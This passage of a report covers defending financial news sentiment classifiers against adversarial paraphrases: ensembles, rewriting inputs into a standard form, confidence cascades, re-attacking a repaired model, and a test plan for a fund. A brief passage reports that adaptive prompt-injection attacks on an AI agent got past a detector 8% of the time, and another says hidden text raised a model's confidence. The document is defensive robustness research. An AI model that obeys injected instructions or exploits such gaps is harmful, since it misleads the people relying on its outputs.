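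A classifier trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or score chatbots' answers. Training on one type of attack often gave little protection against other types, and combining several types worked best. They left paraphrases out of the combination because paraphrase training had added little robustness. But their tests used character edits, word swaps and inserted sentences, so the results provide little evidence on whether paraphrase training protects a classifier against paraphrases.

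Higher accuracy on ordinary text is also poor evidence of robustness. *Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024) reports that adding GPT-4-written sentences to the PhraseBank training data raised F1 by about 1%, but that score was measured on sentences nobody had altered to fool the classifier.

### Combining different model types

If three classifiers vote, an attacker has to change at least two labels to control the result. Suppose a paraphrase changes each classifier's label with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it changes at least two is

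3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Voting among three classifiers greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success with a single rewording, to 2.8%. But with 25 independent attempts, the attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.972^25 = 51% of sentences, compared with 93% against one classifier. If the same paraphrases fool all three classifiers, voting gives no protection.

Leippold and Can Türetken propose combining models with different architectures. FinBERT and FinGPT differ in architecture, but both struggle to compare figures when the sentence has no word such as "rose" or "fell" to show the direction, so combining their votes would still leave some errors. A program that extracts the two figures and compares them would probably help more than another language model. It could vote only on sentences that contain a comparison.

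Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning to stop a trade. *RobustFTS*, a defence for models that forecast from price series, uses disagreement between model types in this way, along with adversarial training and random noise. The share of robust predictions rose from 12.4% to 73.2%, while the error on clean data grew by 2%. Prices are numbers that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, so we can infer little from the size of this gain about how well the defence would work on text.

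*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies word substitution and voting to general sentiment analysis. Voting over variants of one text needs only one model, but it can't correct an error that the model makes on every variant. Like voting across several models, it also multiplies the number of classifications the fund has to run.

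### Rewriting the input into a standard form

Leippold and Can Türetken also propose rewriting each sentence in a standard form before classifying it. If "profit reached 12 million after 10 million" and "profit rose to 12 million from 10 million" become the same standard sentence, they will get the same label.

tommijohnsen objects that financial language has no canonical form. For most news that is right. Nobody has a template for a statement that a long-standing partnership will help a company renew its fleet. Earnings comparisons are more regular, and a program could turn many of them into four fields: the item, the new figure, the old figure and the periods. It could then compare the two figures and look up whether a rise in that item is good news. This would address missing direction words and falling losses.

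*GenFighter* describes a more general method. It looks for inputs that differ from the training data, rewrites them to resemble that data without changing their meaning, and combines several predictions. In the paper's tests, it outperformed other leading defences on general text.

Rewriting adds a model call and a new source of error. If the rewriting model drops the earlier figure, a good classifier will label the rewritten sentence correctly, but that label may be wrong for the original. A model that can rewrite reliably may also be able to label the original sentence directly, so the fund should compare the two-step system with that simpler option.

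### Passing on uncertain cases

In a cascade, a classifier that is cheap to run labels the texts on which it is confident and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) starts with a small model, then uses a large model, then a human expert. It fits a statistical model to 100 examples to convert each model's confidence into an estimated chance of being right, because two models that both report 0.8 confidence may not be equally likely to be right.

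The method works only if a model's confidence indicates how accurate it is. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, calculated confidence from a language model's probabilities for its next word pieces and found that more confident predictions were systematically more accurate. The confidence that Boustanifar and Mansouri's models stated was not a guide to accuracy, so a fund should use the label probabilities where the provider supplies them, or the margin if it runs FinBERT itself.

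A second model can help even if it is not much stronger than the first. *Does System One Transfer* (2026) tested this on emotion labelling in Indonesian regional languages. A decision model called Jev passed the 30% of texts it was least confident about to IndoBERT. Alone, the models had macro F1 scores of 0.629 and 0.647, and together they reached 0.676 because they made errors on different texts. Eight of the nine cascades tested were at least as accurate as the better of their two models. In the ninth, the researchers relied on a small trial and sent too few cases to the second model, so a fund should check its confidence cut-off on fresh text.

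Sending only some texts to the stronger model can cost much less than sending all of them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong* (2026) reports cost reductions of 49% to 81% for three cascades in educational assessment. The OpenAI and Anthropic cascades agreed with human markers at levels statistically indistinguishable from those of the large model alone.

Sending uncertain texts to people costs far more than full automation. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) estimates $31 to $625 per 1,000 texts if a human label costs between $0.05 and $1, compared with under three cents for full automation. The researchers accepted the model's label only if its confidence was at least 0.9, and the figures imply that about 620 of every 1,000 texts went to a person. The estimate assumes that people are always right. For a fast trading system,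 the practical choice may be not to trade on an uncertain headline.

Cascades help more with borderline sentences than with deliberate attacks. Rizvani and colleagues' hidden text raised o3's average confidence by 0.31 and left FinBERT's unchanged, so a rule that escalates only low-confidence cases could let the wrong labels through. Someone with 25 paraphrases could likewise publish the one that the classifier mislabels most confidently. A person still has to review a random sample of the confident cases.

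### Attacking the repaired classifier

Testing a retrained classifier only on the paraphrases that changed the old classifier's labels can overstate the repair. The search chose those paraphrases because the old classifier got them wrong, so any new classifier with a slightly different boundary would label some of them correctly, even if it were just as fragile. Suppose the first search finds label-changing paraphrases for 30 of 100 sentences, and the retrained classifier labels 24 of those 30 correctly, an apparent reduction of 80%. If a fresh search against the retrained classifier changes the labels of 22 of the 100 sentences, the failure rate has fallen from 30% to 22%, a reduction of about 27%.

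To measure how much of the change comes from the attack examples, the tester retrains a control copy without them from a different random starting point and runs the same fresh search on it. A sentence and all its paraphrases must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, the classifier can score well by remembering the sentence.

A defence that stops old attacks can still fail against new ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested a detector that protects AI agents from instructions planted in what they read. On one benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks from a fixed collection never succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 8% of the time.

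A weak search can miss attacks that would succeed. Tamber and colleagues considered 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, and found that smaller searches made models look misleadingly robust. *FraudBench* (2026), which covers tables of financial data, shows that it also matters when the search applies limits on realistic changes. On one loan dataset, a search that ignored these limits and discarded impossible results afterwards was left with an average of 3.7 successful attacks, while one that respected the limits throughout found 2,832. A paraphrase search can fail in the same way if it uses up its attempts on extreme rewordings that a later check rejects. Adversarial training was the strongest defence tested in *FraudBench*, while a simple check for unusual values was unreliable.

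A report on a repair should give accuracy on unaltered text alongside the new flip rate. Otherwise, a classifier that merely answers "neutral" more often would look like a successful repair. Both figures should cover the complete system, including any steps that clean text, rewrite it or pass cases on, because each step can cause errors on ordinary text.

### Why a passed test expires

The news changes over time, even if the classifier stays the same. Sun, Xiao and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025, presented at the finance conference ICAIF), using news about 110 large US companies, ten from each of eleven sectors. Their models forecast the next day's share return directly from the news, without a sentiment label.

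The researchers trained and tested each model separately in four periods, using the later articles in each period for testing. The LSTM and the feature model both used word frequencies, and the feature model also used sentence embeddings. The text model was DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Period | LSTM | Text model | Feature model |
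|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2019 | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| January–23 March 2020 | 3.74 | 40.95 | 32.02 |
| May–1 July 2020 | 3.48 | 4.44 | 3.76 |
| 15 February–15 June 2022 | 6.47 | 5.09 | 7.01 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is more stable in a crisis. But the figure of 3.74 is hard to believe, because it corresponds to a typical error of only about 1.9 percentage points, and the last fifth of that period fell in March 2020, when the S&P 500 moved by more than 4% on most days. The large errors of the other two models may reflect those price swings as much as any change in language. Because the researchers retrained the models in each period, the table does not show what happens when a fund keeps using an old model.

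They also propose four measures of robustness:

- The Financial Causal Attribution Score is the share of forecasts that point the same way as the causal claims in the article.
- Patent Cliff Sensitivity is the average change in the forecast after an edit such as replacing "growth" with "decline".
- Temporal Semantic Volatility is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive texts.
- The Logical Consistency Score measures how well the article supports the forecast, according to an inference model or GPT-4.

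The second measure needs careful interpretation because Sun and colleagues treat a small change in the forecast as a sign of stability, even though replacing "growth" with "decline" should lower a good model's forecast. The first measure should lie between 0 and 1, but their case study of JPMorgan and Apple gives values from −2.10 to 2.15, so those values must be for a different quantity.

Sun and colleagues' third measure gives the most useful result for sentiment testing. It compares reports of similar events, such as quarterly earnings. The average distance between reports was about 0.9 within one period and about 1.8 between periods, so journalists seem to describe the same kind of event differently as the economy changes. The vocabulary of all the news also shifted, most of all between early 2020 and 2022. (The paper gives the size of that shift as both 0.24 and 0.27.) These results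 don't show how many sentiment labels would change, but they are a good reason not to assume that a flip rate from 2019 headlines still held in 2022.

The model can change too. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) tested models that developers had compressed to use fewer computing resources, and argues that an evaluation holds only for the exact version tested. Compression did little harm to multiple-choice answers, but problems appeared in open-ended ones. A sentiment label is closer to a multiple-choice answer, so the effect may be small, but the labels of texts near the boundary between two classes could still change.

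### A test plan for a headline classifier

Consider a fund that trades on single headlines and wants to test a repaired three-label classifier. It expects ordinary rewording to flip about 10% of labels and wants a 95% interval of ±3 percentage points. The number of headlines it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384.

The fund draws the headlines at random from recent news, only one per event, and has three people label them without seeing the classifier's answers. It keeps these headlines out of all training.

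| Test | Texts | Attempts per text | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered headlines | 384 | 1 | Accuracy and macro F1 |
| Ordinary rewording | The same 384 | 1 | Flip rate and weighted penalty |
| Search for a harmful paraphrase | The same 384 | 25 | Share of headlines with any flip |
| Rising and falling profits and losses | 200 pairs | 1 | Pass rate for each of the four combinations |
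| Look-alike letters and hidden text | 100 | 5 kinds of edit | Changed labels and lost company names |

To test ordinary rewording, the fund should use other agencies' headlines about the same event where it can. The search for paraphrases that change the classifier's label needs 9,600 paraphrases, and at least half should come from a different language model than the one that wrote the training examples. If the search changes the label for 30% of the headlines, the margin of error is about ±4.6 percentage points. With 50 pairs for each combination of profit or loss and rise or fall, a 90% pass rate has a margin of error of about ±8 points, which is precise enough to reveal a classifier that regularly misreads falling losses.

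People then read every reworded headline that flipped, mixed with a random sample of those that did not, and label them without seeing the originals. Suppose 38 of the 384 rewordings flipped, and the annotators decide that 10 of them deserved a new label. They also reject 5% of the sample that did not flip, which suggests that about 329 of the other 346 were sound. The corrected flip rate is

28 / (28 + 329) = 7.8%.

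Before it sees any results, the fund sets a penalty for each type of flip and decides what average penalty and what loss of accuracy it will accept. It might set a penalty of 1 for a flip that removes a trade, 2 for one that creates a trade and 5 for one that reverses a trade. If 15 of the 28 genuine flips remove a trade, 10 create one and 3 reverse one, the average penalty is (15 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 357 = 0.14.

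To compare the old and repaired classifiers, the fund runs both on the same headlines. Say that, in another test of 384 sound rewordings, 27 flip only the old classifier, 12 flip only the repaired one and 11 flip both. The flip rates are 9.9% and 6.0%, a difference of 3.9 points. Its 95% interval is

3.9 ± 1.96 × √(27 + 12 − 15²/384) / 384 × 100 = 3.9 ± 3.2 points.

The repair probably helped, but the true gain could be less than one point. In the search, the fund attacks each classifier separately, using the same number of attempts for each.

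One pass is not enough for a system in daily use. Risk.net's topic page, *Large language models (LLMs)*, lists an article in favour of continuous verification, with tests of individual decisions. A small fund could repeat the full plan every quarter and whenever one of these events occurs:

- The provider changes or compresses the model, or the fund changes the instruction, the cut-off or the cleaning program.
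- The fund adds a news supplier, a language or a new type of text.
- Someone publishes an attack that the plan does not cover.
- A crisis or a change in interest rates alters the vocabulary of the news.
- The share of neutral labels, or of cases passed to a person, moves outside its usual range.

Each retest should use the old headlines and a fresh sample. A different result on the old headlines means the system has changed, while a worse result only on the fresh ones suggests that the news has changed. The fund should replace the old headlines once developers have used the classifier's errors on them to guide a repair, because the classifier may have been tuned to get those particular headlines right.
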